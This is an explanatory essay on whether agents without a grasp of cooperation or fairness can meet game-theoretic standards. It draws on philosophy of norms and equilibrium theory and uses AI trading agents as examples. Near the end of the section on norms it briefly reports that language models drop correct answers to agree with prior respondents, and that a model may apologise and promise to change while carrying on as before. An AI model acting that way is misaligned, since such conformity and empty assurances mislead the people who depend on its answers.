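# Can agents with no grasp of cooperation or fairness meet the standards of game theory?

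## The question and the terms it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. The agents may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944, and economists, biologists and computer scientists now use it to work out which actions are stable, efficient or fair. A separate question is whether an agent needs any idea of cooperation or fairness to act as the theory prescribes. Philosophers were arguing about a version of this question long before game theory existed.

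In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that a child buys as cheaply from him as anyone else. His customers are served honestly, but Kant denies that this is enough to make the merchant honest. Where there is plenty of trade, a shopkeeper's own advantage requires fixed prices, and there is no reason to suppose that he acts out of love for his customers. He does what duty requires, but out of self-interest. Kant thinks this matters because such conformity is "contingent and precarious". The merchant has a reason to charge the child a fair price only as long as trade is busy. Later in the book Kant makes the same point about promises. Someone who tells the truth only because they fear the consequences of lying may sometimes gain a lot by lying, even if telling the truth is safer.

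The philosopher Velleman adds another shopkeeper to the example. This man gives the same change as the first, but he would like to shortchange his customers and refrains only because morality forbids it.

The same case can arise in software. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Project Swap*, an experiment in which its employees each brought in a book to give away. Each then sent a software agent onto a trading floor to pitch, haggle and strike deals with other people's agents. The agents ran on Claude, the company's language model (an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer, reason and act). Suppose, going beyond the experiment, that two agents in such a market both describe their books accurately and keep their bargains. One does so because it predicts that a false description would lose it later trades. The other treats an accurate description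 as something trading partners owe each other. Perhaps no existing program is like the second agent. If one were, its record of completed trades would look the same as the first agent's, just as the two shopkeepers' tills would.

### One game

We need a game to say anything exact about such agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each player and a payoff function for each player. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do at every point where a choice might come up. If each player moves only once, without seeing the others' moves, a strategy is just an action. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player.

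The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried it on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a simple exchange of goods can have the same structure. Suppose two agents in the book market have agreed to swap books by post. Each can send its book (cooperate) or keep it (defect), and neither learns what the other did until it is too late to change. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

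| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have traditional names. The 5 is the temptation, which goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. The 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, the 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and the 0 is the sucker's payoff, which goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

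A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So defection is Row's best response in both cases, and it is Column's too because the game is symmetric. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation.

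A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own, so each strategy is a best response to the others. In this game, either player at 3, 3 gains 2 points by switching to defection. At 0, 5 and 5, 0, the player who cooperated gains 1 point by switching. At 1, 1, a player who switches falls to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. Letting the players randomise adds no others, because any chance of cooperating lowers a player's expected payoff.

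Letting the two agents talk beforehand does not help either. If Row believes Column's promise to send the book, Row can get 5 instead of 3 by keeping its own book. Column can see this and has the same incentive. Game theorists call an agreement that can't be enforced "cheap talk".

In game theory, a payoff represents everything a player cares about, not just selfish gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives this as a standard reply to the natural objection that decent players would simply cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Prisoners who would rather serve extra years than live with the shame of a bad joint result have different payoffs, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Unselfish players can still be in one. *Game Theory* gives the example of two saints who care only about feeding hungry children, but in different cities, and who face a prisoner's dilemma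 because of an aid agency's rules for dividing its money.

The reply is correct, but it makes the question about motives hard to ask. If a sense of obligation changes the payoffs, an agent with that sense and one without it are never playing the same game, so nobody can compare how they play it. Experimenters and software designers avoid this problem by fixing something they can count, such as money or points, and leaving open what else the players care about. The numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 are best read this way. But mutual defection is then the equilibrium only for players who care about nothing except the points.

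### Which standard?

A solution concept is a rule that picks out certain outcomes of a game as its solution. Nash equilibrium is a solution concept based on stability. Flood and Dresher were interested in their game because they thought it was a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games, since both players prefer another outcome to the equilibrium.

Efficiency is another standard. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make some player better off without making another worse off. Fairness is harder to pin down, and theorists have proposed several rival rules for it. For two players in identical positions, though, the simplest rule is that they should get the same. Applied to the swap, the three standards give these results:

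| Outcome | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium | Efficient | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Only one defects | 5, 0 | no | yes | no |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | yes | no | yes |

No outcome passes all three tests. The 5, 0 outcome in the middle row is efficient in the technical sense, since every other outcome gives less to the player who has 5. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that is both efficient and equal. Neither test is enough on its own to identify it, because exploitation is also efficient and mutual defection is also equal.

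With these payoffs, the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. A player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. To rule out gains from alternating, many authors add to the definition of the game the condition that the reward must be at least as large as the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff.

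It follows that "this agent meets the standards of game theory" is an incomplete statement. A program with a single instruction, *defect*, plays its part in the equilibrium perfectly. Two copies of it earn 2 points between them in a game where 6 were available. A program with the single instruction *cooperate* does its part in the efficient and equal outcome, and in doing so chooses a strictly dominated action, which is about as clear a mistake as a player can make by the standard of individual rationality. In a single round of this game, meeting one standard means failing another. (When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can be stable as well, under certain conditions.)

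Efficiency and equality are properties of outcomes, which depend on both players' moves, but an agent controls only its own move. If it cooperates and its partner defects, it gets 0 and its partner gets 5, though the cooperator did nothing to make the outcome unequal. The sensible way to judge a single agent is by whether its action belongs to an outcome that the standard selects, whatever its partner does.

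### Three drivers at a red light

Fixing the standard doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does, which is the question that bothered Kant. Suppose three drivers each stop at a red light.

One of the three drivers has not noticed the light and braked because the car in front did. To *conform* is to act as a standard prescribes, whatever causes the action. All three drivers conform, and so does a car that happens to stall at the line. An agent *merely conforms* when it conforms but has no further relation to the standard.

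Another driver sees the light and the camera above it, and stops only to avoid a fine. This is *incentive-tracking*, which means acting as a standard prescribes because, and only as long as, doing so benefits the agent. Kant's merchant is an example, as is the trading agent that describes its books accurately for the sake of later trades.

The last driver stops because the light is red, and sees this as a reason for anyone at the junction to stop. This driver would also wait at an empty crossing with no camera, would think badly of someone who drove through, and would accept the same criticism for doing so. Such a driver is *norm-guided*, meaning that they do what a standard prescribes because they treat it as a reason that binds themselves and others. The red-light rule is both a law and a social norm, which is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and think they ought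 to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from regular patterns of behaviour, such as brushing one's teeth in the morning, which most people do regardless of what they expect of others.

An observer could not tell the three drivers apart by watching the junction on one ordinary afternoon, but might by changing the circumstances. The inattentive driver goes through if there is no car in front, and the driver who was worried about the fine goes through if there is no camera and the road is clear. The distinction therefore depends partly on what an agent would do in situations that have not come up, and partly on what it does besides complying, such as criticising other people.

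Legal philosophy draws a similar distinction. In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), Shapiro explains H. L. A. Hart's contrast between the "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid its penalties, and a person who accepts a legal rule as a standard for the whole group. Hart requires less of people's motives than Kant does. Kant holds that an action has moral worth only if it comes from duty, so a kind person who helps others for enjoyment earns no moral credit. On Hart's account, people can accept a rule for almost any reason, including long-term self-interest, and a judge may apply the law simply to collect a salary.

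Norm-guidance, in the sense used for the driver, is closer to Hart's idea. The agent must treat the rule as a reason when acting, but need not have pure motives. Some cases are borderline. A trader who decided years ago, for selfish reasons, to be strictly honest, and who no longer checks whether each honest act pays, seems norm-guided. The case is much less clear if the trader would start checking again once the sums got large enough.

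Moving up through the three descriptions also does not always improve play. In the one-shot swap, the equilibrium is to defect. An incentive-tracking agent that cares only about its points will do so, as can a one-line program, but an agent that feels bound by its promise will send the book and fail the test.

### Two questions

One question is how far an agent can get towards the standards of stable, efficient and fair outcomes if it merely conforms and follows incentives, without treating any rule as binding. Much work on cooperation is framed in a way that leaves this open. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes problems of cooperation as cases in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, without mentioning motives. In one example, a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car is willing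 to make room, but only if the first commits to moving along and not staying in its lane. If the first car keeps that commitment, for whatever reason, both get what they wanted.

The other question is whether anyone who relies on an agent should care which of the three descriptions fits it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, addresses a similar question. The team distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them "based on morally relevant considerations". All three drivers perform well at the light, but only the norm-guided one is clearly competent. The two distinctions do not match exactly, because a driver who stopped out of concern for pedestrians, with no thought of any rule, would presumably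 count as competent too. The team holds that assessing competence is critical for predicting what a model will do and for deciding how far the public should trust it.

That is a claim about prediction, and it needs evidence. If trade in the town stays busy, a weekly customer of Kant's merchant might never have reason to wonder why the prices are fair. Whether the customer should wonder anyway depends on how likely trade is to slow down sharply and what the merchant would do if it did.

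## What it takes to follow a norm

A norm-guided driver treats a red light as a reason to stop, and we recognise this easily in people. To tell whether a chimpanzee, a trading program or a language model can do the same, we first need to know what treating something as a reason consists of. Philosophers and scientists give very different answers, ranging from strict accounts on which only creatures that can argue about rules can follow them to loose ones on which a community of fish could have norms.

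### Two ways to get rules wrong

A trader can't follow a rule just by having it in mind and applying it if every application requires a further rule. Suppose the rule is to describe a book accurately, and the book has a cracked spine. The trader has to decide whether "lightly worn" is accurate. If that takes a rule about wear, the trader then has to decide whether a cracked spine counts as wear or damage, which would take another rule, and so on without end. Wittgenstein made this regress famous in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). As Janović and Babič (2026) explain in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars faced a version of it about language. If children had to learn the rules of their first language as explicit rules, they would already need another language to represent them in.

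On the opposite view, an agent needs no rule in its head, and following a rule is just behaving regularly in line with it. Suppose a trading agent has kept forty bargains, all for cheap books. Its record fits the rule "keep every bargain", but it also fits "keep bargains for cheap books" and "keep forty bargains, then stop". If the agent breaks its forty-first bargain, we want to say that it has done something wrong, but its record still fits the last of these rules. Some rule will fit whatever an agent does, so this view leaves no way for an agent to make a mistake by breaking a rule.

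In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom calls these views regulism and regularism and rejects both. He starts from how speakers treat one another. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and others keep track of what that person is now committed and entitled to say and object when it is inconsistent. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person still can't infer that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green, so its squawk commits it to nothing. On Brandom's account, an agent grasps a norm only if it can take on commitments and hold others to theirs. Most adults can do this, but a program whose only instruction is *cooperate* can't, however well it plays.

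Brandom sees a difficulty here. If holding someone to a commitment is only a tendency to react, by frowning or refusing to trade, then the old problem returns, because a record of reactions also fits many rules. He replies that the reactions must themselves be correct or incorrect, and that norms always rest on further norms. This may well be right, but then no list of behaviours could settle whether a machine follows a norm. A language model can infer that a red light isn't green, and it can complain when a trading partner breaks a promise. Whether it has thereby committed itself to anything seems to depend on whether we are right to treat it as committed.

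### Behaviour that training has shaped

Sellars had looked for a middle way decades earlier. In *Language, Rules and Behavior*, he distinguishes action that merely conforms to a rule from action that occurs because of the rule. If he trains an animal to sit up when he snaps his fingers, its behaviour fits the generalisation "this animal sits up when my fingers snap", but we would hardly say that the animal acts on a rule. In people, he thinks, a rule is also an embodied generalisation, but one that "tends to make itself true" by inhibiting whatever would falsify it. People also express rules with words such as "correct" and "proper", which distinguish rules from descriptions of what happens.

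That leaves a gap between the animal and the person who knows the rule, which Sellars later filled with *pattern-governed behaviour*. By his definition, quoted in Akagi's *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (2009), behaviour is pattern-governed if it shows a pattern because something has selectively reinforced the tendency to produce that pattern and eliminated tendencies that don't fit it. The agent need not intend the pattern. For example, natural selection reinforced the dances bees use to direct each other to food. A falling stone also behaves regularly, but its behaviour isn't pattern-governed because no selection produced it.

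Sellars also distinguishes two kinds of rule. "If you have made a promise, keep it" is an *ought-to-do*, which only an agent that can act because of the rule can satisfy. "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour" is an *ought-to-be*, which a clock can satisfy or fall short of without being able to act. Children begin with ought-to-bes. Adults who already know the language reward a child for moving from "it has been raining" to "the streets are wet", and eventually the child makes the move unprompted. This stops the regress because the child needs no earlier language to understand the rule. The child can still make errors by saying things that the adults were not trying to reinforce.

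The behavior of a trained neural network fits Sellars's definition of pattern-governed behavior almost exactly. Training changes a language model's parameters so that some outputs become more likely and others less likely, and the model never has to intend the resulting pattern. If a model learns to keep bargains this way, its bargain-keeping is pattern-governed.

But this standard is easy to meet. Akagi counts a well-maintained clock as pattern-governed, because its designer, maker and keeper all select for accurate striking. By that reasoning, the one-line program *cooperate* presumably qualifies too, since somebody chose the line. Sellars requires more of a mature speaker, who must also grasp ought-to-dos. Such a speaker can correct other people and train the next generation. Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers during training, so the difference between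 mature speakers and language models is less clear than it used to be.

A training history is finite, so it can fit more than one rule. If a network was trained on forty bargains, all for cheap books, its history fits "keep every bargain" and "keep bargains for cheap books" equally well. If it then breaks a forty-first, for an expensive book, the developers can call this a mistake by their own standard, but the history of reinforcement doesn't show that the network had acquired any standard that it broke. Adults would still be there to correct a child who did this, but a network that is no longer in training may have nobody to correct it.

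Some philosophers would not worry much about the network's lack of understanding. Janović and Babič compare Sellars with Paul Horwich, who holds that a word gets its meaning from the law that best explains how people use it. The law is an idealisation, like the gas laws in physics, and actual speakers deviate from it. On this view, speakers use a word correctly if their use is close enough to the community's, and they need no special inner state of understanding. If we extend this from words to bargains, a well-trained network could follow the rule as well as anyone, and a broken bargain would be a deviation from the ideal law. But someone still has to say which law is the ideal one, because several laws are consistent with the forty bargains that were kept.

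### Expectations about other people

Cristina Bicchieri's account, set out in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), asks less about how an agent applies a rule and more about when it wants to comply. Suppose the rule among book traders is "send the book you promised". Bicchieri's definition then works like this:

1. A trader knows the rule and knows which situations it covers.
2. The trader may hold an *empirical expectation*, a belief that enough other traders do in fact send their books.
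3. The trader may also hold a *normative expectation*, a belief that enough others think one ought to send them, and perhaps that they are prepared to punish anyone who doesn't.
4. The trader prefers to send the book *on condition that* both expectations hold.

The norm exists if enough traders know the rule and have this conditional preference. They follow it only if enough of them also have the two expectations, so a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it.

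The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Colin Turnbull's 1972 report on the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he studied them. They hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch, and they made an effort to avoid receiving gifts. The norm of reciprocity must still have held, since otherwise they would have had no obligations to avoid, but a count of how often they shared would have suggested that it had died out. Expectations can also be wrong. In one set of interviews, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A norm could survive in such a case because everyone is mistaken about everyone else.

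We can see what a norm of this kind does to the swap by adding it to the payoffs. Suppose a trader who keeps the book while the partner sends theirs loses the equivalent of 3 points, whether through guilt or through fear of punishment. Keeping it when the partner does the same costs nothing extra, because the trader no longer expects compliance. The 5 for exploiting a cooperator then falls to 2:

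| | Column sends | Column keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Row sends** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row keeps** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row now does better by sending if Column sends, but still does better by keeping if Column keeps. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and any loss greater than 2 points would have the same effect. The norm makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee it. Which equilibrium the traders reach depends on what they expect of each other.

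An agent follows a norm in Bicchieri's sense only if it has beliefs about what others believe ought to happen. A trading program that stores only its partners' past moves has, at best, something like an empirical expectation, which is a belief about what others will do. Psychologists and economists can shift people's empirical expectations separately from their beliefs about what others think ought to happen, and they could in principle try the same experiments on a language model.

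Bicchieri is much less strict about motives. A trader who sends books only because others expect it and would punish a failure can satisfy all four conditions, and so can one who thinks the expectation is legitimate. Her account therefore includes both incentive-tracking and norm-guided agents. Someone who would keep promises even where nobody else did or cared is following a personal moral rule. Kant would think more highly of this person, but Bicchieri would not call that rule a social norm.

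### Norms without a psychology

Few researchers would credit a monkey with beliefs about what other monkeys think ought to happen. Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *In search of animal normativity*, therefore leave psychological requirements out of their definition. Researchers can't agree on what these requirements are even for humans. Some theories trace norms to a dedicated mental system for learning and enforcing rules, while others appeal to shared intentions, the control of skilled action or ordinary reinforcement learning. This disagreement affects how people interpret the evidence. For example, chimpanzees rarely punish rule-breakers on behalf of third parties, which suggests that they have no norms if a motive to do so is part of having norms, but suggests very little on other theories.

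Westra and colleagues follow the example of research on animal culture. In the 1990s, sceptics insisted that real culture required teaching and imitation, and the debate stalled. Progress resumed when researchers began to look for traditions in behaviour first and ask about mechanisms afterwards. They have since identified cultural practices in species from chimpanzees to fruit flies.

The equivalent for norms is a *normative regularity*, which Westra and colleagues define as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained if individuals stick to it because of how others react when they do or don't. The reactions can be harmful, such as aggression or exclusion, or rewarding, such as status or continued company. Nobody has to intend them as punishment. A pattern is still socially maintained if group members keep their distance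 only because unusual behaviour confuses them, as long as this discourages the behaviour. Animals that all drink from the only water source in a dry landscape don't have a norm of drinking there, since a solitary animal would do the same. Copying alone isn't enough for a norm either.

On this definition, a norm belongs to a community, and no individual member has to understand cooperation or fairness. A group made up entirely of agents that track incentives could have many norms, if the incentives came from the other members.

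Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, adapt the idea to AI systems and make it measurable. For social maintenance, the agents must be able to affect one another. Each must have a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about, and others must be able to help or harm that stake. Anagnou and Salge also add a condition that Westra and colleagues do not impose, which is that similar communities could have ended up with a different pattern. This gives three tests:

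1. *Regularity.* Does behaviour become more uniform across the population?
2. *Social maintenance.* If the experimenter removes the agents' means of affecting each other's stakes, does the regularity disappear? (One that survives still counts if the same community maintained it earlier, as with norms that people have internalised.)
3. *Multiple equilibria.* If the experimenter runs the system many times under similar conditions, does it settle on different patterns in different runs?

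Driving on a particular side of the road passes the test. Almost everyone in a given country keeps to the same side. Drivers have an obvious stake in not crashing, and each can endanger the others by driving on the wrong side. Without other traffic or police, a driver would have little reason to keep to either side. The side also varies by country, with the British and Japanese driving on the left and the French and Americans on the right.

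The race for speed in high-frequency trading fails the test for a norm because it has only one possible outcome. Trading firms compete to react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals, because the fastest firm takes the profit. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting it to 8.5. All the firms invest in speed, so their behaviour is regular. Anagnou and Salge accept that it is also socially maintained, because each firm's speed affects the others' profits and a firm without competitors wouldn't invest in speed. But the race always ends in the same place, at whatever speed current technology allows. If every firm held back, the first one to invest would undo the arrangement, and the others have no way to punish it. Only a change to the market itself, such as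 replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, removes the race. Anagnou and Salge call this *social scaffolding*, because the structure of the interaction determines the result. They contrast it with pricing algorithms that punish each other's price cuts, where many outcomes are possible.

The multiple-equilibria test gives odder results with language models. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, agents from a population of 24 met in random pairs and each chose a name from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The populations settled on shared names, which differed between runs, so the convention passes the test, but only weakly, because the models favoured some names. Flint and colleagues later studied larger populations by simulating agents that chose between two words with probabilities taken from language models. Above a certain size,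 every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. By this test, the same habit of matching one's partner is therefore a norm in a small population and social scaffolding in a large one, even though each agent chooses in the same way.

This suggests that the test detects whether a rule is arbitrary, which is different from whether it is binding. If every human society came to forbid unprovoked killing because societies that allowed it fell apart, the prohibition would fail the test, but it would be strange to conclude that it wasn't a norm. Driving on the left passes the test, even though a purely selfish driver who expects others to keep left has good reason to do the same. Many philosophers would therefore call it a convention and reserve "norm" for rules that people may be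 tempted to break.

The three tests add something to Sellars's account of training. When a prompt lists several earlier participants who all gave the same wrong answer, language models often abandon a correct answer to agree with them, even though these participants are only lines of text and can't react. Anagnou and Salge call such conformity an *emulated regularity*, because the people whose writing went into the training data maintained it and the models' own community never has. They accept that human raters do a kind of social maintenance when they reward a model's answers, but the rewards stop once the model is in use. A habit can thus be pattern-governed without being a norm among the agents that have it. Researchers would have to let the models reward and punish each other, and then watch what they do, to find out whether the habit could become a norm. Anagnou and Salge warn that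 a model may apologise for an offence and promise to change, and then carry on as before.

### Can self-interest bind?

None of these accounts explains why an agent that cares only about its own payoffs should regard a norm as binding. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to derive an answer from rational choice by comparing two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action with the highest payoff. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate too, even when defecting would give it a higher payoff, provided that the joint result is reasonably efficient and fair. It defects against everyone else. Gauthier argues that a self-interested agent choosing between these dispositions would choose to be a constrained maximiser.

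The argument depends on how well agents can read each other. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits it. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the averages are:

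- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4*rq*

Compared with mutual defection, an agent gains 2 points from cooperation, gains 4 from exploiting someone, and loses 1 from being exploited. Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones when *p*/*q* is greater than 2 + (1 − *r*)/2*r*, where *r* is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q*. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximisers then average 1.7 points and straightforward ones 1.4. If *q* doubles to 0.4, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8, so straightforward maximisers do better. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, *p* must be more than 6.5 times *q*.

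The main objection is that a disposition can be worth having even though acting on it is irrational. Once a trader's evident honesty has persuaded a partner to send a book, the trader still gains by keeping their own. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the general point that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally, but the resulting acts are still irrational. Binmore's argument against Kant in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) applies equally well to Gauthier. Economists derive a player's payoffs from the player's choices, so the 5 and the 3 in the table already mean that the player would defect against a known cooperator. A player who wouldn't defect is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

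Gauthier replied that we should judge an action by the disposition or plan it belongs to. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he proposed that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The honest trader gets 3, whereas a trader nobody trusted would have got 1, so sending the book passes this test. Carrying out a threat that failed to deter anyone usually doesn't, because you would have been better off never making it.

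This standard is attractive for agents that live by plans, but it is a rival to best response, and a trader can reject it and keep the book without contradiction. It also requires little understanding of obligation. A program that identifies cooperators well enough, and is instructed to cooperate with any it identifies, could in principle do much of what a constrained maximiser does.

Binmore thinks the project is a mistake. He quotes Gauthier's remark that "Were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous", and rejects it. In his view, people rarely face a true one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They mostly deal with each other repeatedly, and repeated games tend to have many equilibria, so the difficulty is getting everyone to the same one.

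Binmore gives the example of a honeymoon couple who have lost each other in New York and must each decide where to go that evening. Adam prefers boxing and Eve prefers ballet, but both would rather be together than apart. Meeting at the boxing and meeting at the ballet are both efficient equilibria, so the couple can't use stability or efficiency to choose between them. Binmore thinks fairness evolved to make such choices. Once a group has settled on an equilibrium, nobody gains by leaving it, so nothing else is needed to bind them to it. He notes that people in hunter-gatherer societies usually share food because others will punish them if they don't, but hoard it secretly when they think they can get away with it. Most punishments are tiny, such as a slightly gruffer greeting, and often neither side notices them.

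Binmore also thinks our fairness norms all resemble John Rawls's *original position*, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Two foragers who can't tell which of them will find food tomorrow have good reason to agree to share. Each has to imagine being the unlucky one, and Binmore suggests it is a fairly short step from there to imagining being the other person. He expects this structure to be universal, while the weight people give to one person's gains against another's varies between cultures.

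Robert Sugden objected, in a comment published with Binmore's lecture, that Binmore's theory is far too elaborate. When one driver wants to turn across another's path at a crossroads, the theory seems to require each of them to reconstruct a hypothetical bargain between the two. Sugden says that in his experience whoever arrives first goes first. He follows this rule because he expects others to follow it, and he sees a driver who pushes in as unfair because he relies on the rule. Neither his behaviour nor his sense of unfairness requires an original position.

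Binmore replied that a Nash equilibrium can represent either what rational players would choose or the point at which an evolutionary process stops. The drivers need not calculate anything, because evolution may have produced people who behave as though they had. This answers the worry about mental arithmetic at crossroads, but it doesn't show that human fairness norms share the structure of the original position rather than being a collection of simple conventions like Sugden's. Binmore concedes that his method is speculative. Critics of evolutionary models also complain that these models leave out the motives that make an act fair.

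Neither man thinks people need to understand a fairness norm to use it. Binmore compares us to Molière's Monsieur Jourdain, who had spoken prose all his life without knowing it. But a norm that only selects among equilibria gives no reason to be fair when the fair outcome isn't an equilibrium, as in a single swap with a stranger. Gauthier's constrained maximiser would send the book if it judged the stranger to be a constrained maximiser too. Binmore's rational player would keep it, though Binmore suspects that real people sometimes send it because they treat a single meeting as if it were one of many.

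## What game theory's solution concepts require of the players

Binmore and Sugden agree that drivers at a crossroads can reach an equilibrium without working anything out. Game theorists have proved many results about when players reach stable, efficient or fair outcomes, and each result rests on assumptions about what the players know, believe or want. We can check whether the assumptions behind the main results include a grasp of cooperation or fairness.

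### Nash's two arguments

The mathematician John Nash developed his idea of equilibrium in his 1950 doctoral thesis at Princeton. Its last pages give two different arguments for expecting players to reach an equilibrium. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) points out that Nash published neither argument elsewhere. For decades most economists knew only the argument about rational players.

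Suppose a theory predicts how rational players will play a game, and the players know both the game and the theory. If the prediction isn't a Nash equilibrium, at least one player gains by departing from it, so the prediction fails. For example, a theory that predicted mutual cooperation in a single swap would fail because Row, knowing the prediction, would keep the book. The argument assumes that the players are rational, know the whole game and can deduce the prediction, and that the theory makes only one prediction. Nash called this interpretation "rationalistic and idealizing".

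His other argument, which he called the mass-action interpretation, assumes much less. He supposed a large population for each role in the game, with members drawn at random to play repeatedly. They need not do any complex reasoning or know how the game works, or even that they are playing one. They only have to notice how well each strategy has done. If they then use only the strategies that do best against the average behaviour of the others, that average behaviour is a Nash equilibrium by definition.

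Whether a population reaches a Nash equilibrium depends on how its members adjust their strategies. The economist Jörgen Weibull compares two kinds of adjustment in his part of *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. If people move towards strategies that would do better than average, even ones that nobody uses yet, they can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. People who only copy successful neighbours can settle at other points too. If every trader in a market has always sent the promised book, there is no defector to copy, so everyone goes on earning 3 points a swap. This isn't an equilibrium, because a trader who kept a book would get 5. Once a single trader does so by mistake, the others start to copy that trader. Weibull shows that a resting point which survives small disturbances of this kind must be a Nash equilibrium. Agents that understand very little may therefore cooperate for longer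 than cleverer ones, but only until one of them happens to try a strategy that earns more points.

### What players must know about each other

Nash's argument about rational players leaves open how much they must know. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, answer this with a series of theorems. They call a player rational if the player's action gives the highest expected payoff given the player's beliefs. They start with the almost trivial observation that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are rational.

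Usually players can only guess what others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call such a guess, expressed as probabilities, a *conjecture*. In a game with two players, if both know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This is because if Column thinks Row might send the book, and knows that Row is rational, then sending must be a best response to what Row believes about Column. The same holds with the players reversed, so each conjecture contains only best responses to the other.

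With three or more players, these conditions are not enough. Suppose Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and Rowena wins if they match. In equilibrium, each shows heads half the time. A third player, Matt, can take a safe 2 points or bet that they will match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing otherwise. If they match half the time, the bet is worth 1.5 on average, so he should take the 2. But suppose Matt thinks they will match three-quarters of the time, while agreeing that each player is equally likely to show heads or tails. He then values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. All three players are rational and know everyone's conjectures, yet they are not in equilibrium.

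To rule this out, Aumann and Brandenburger add two conditions. The players must have a *common prior*, meaning their beliefs differ only because they have different information. Their conjectures must also be *common knowledge*, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

These conditions are demanding, but they concern only the game and what the players believe about one another. In Bicchieri's terms, the players need accurate empirical expectations but no normative ones. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can "blunder into" an equilibrium without knowing much. Two copies of the program *defect*, for example, reach one without having any beliefs. The theorems also don't explain why players act as they do. Aumann and Brandenburger describe their approach as "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what." Equilibrium play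 therefore doesn't show that an agent has the knowledge described in the theorems, let alone anything more.

### Cooperation through retaliation

In the swap, cooperation can become stable if the same two traders may meet again. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose both traders use *permanent retaliation*, which means sending the book until someone has defected and keeping it in every later round.

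If neither defects, each expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A trader who defects now gets 5, and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

A trader who defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain if the traders expect at least one more round on average.

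| Continuation probability | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

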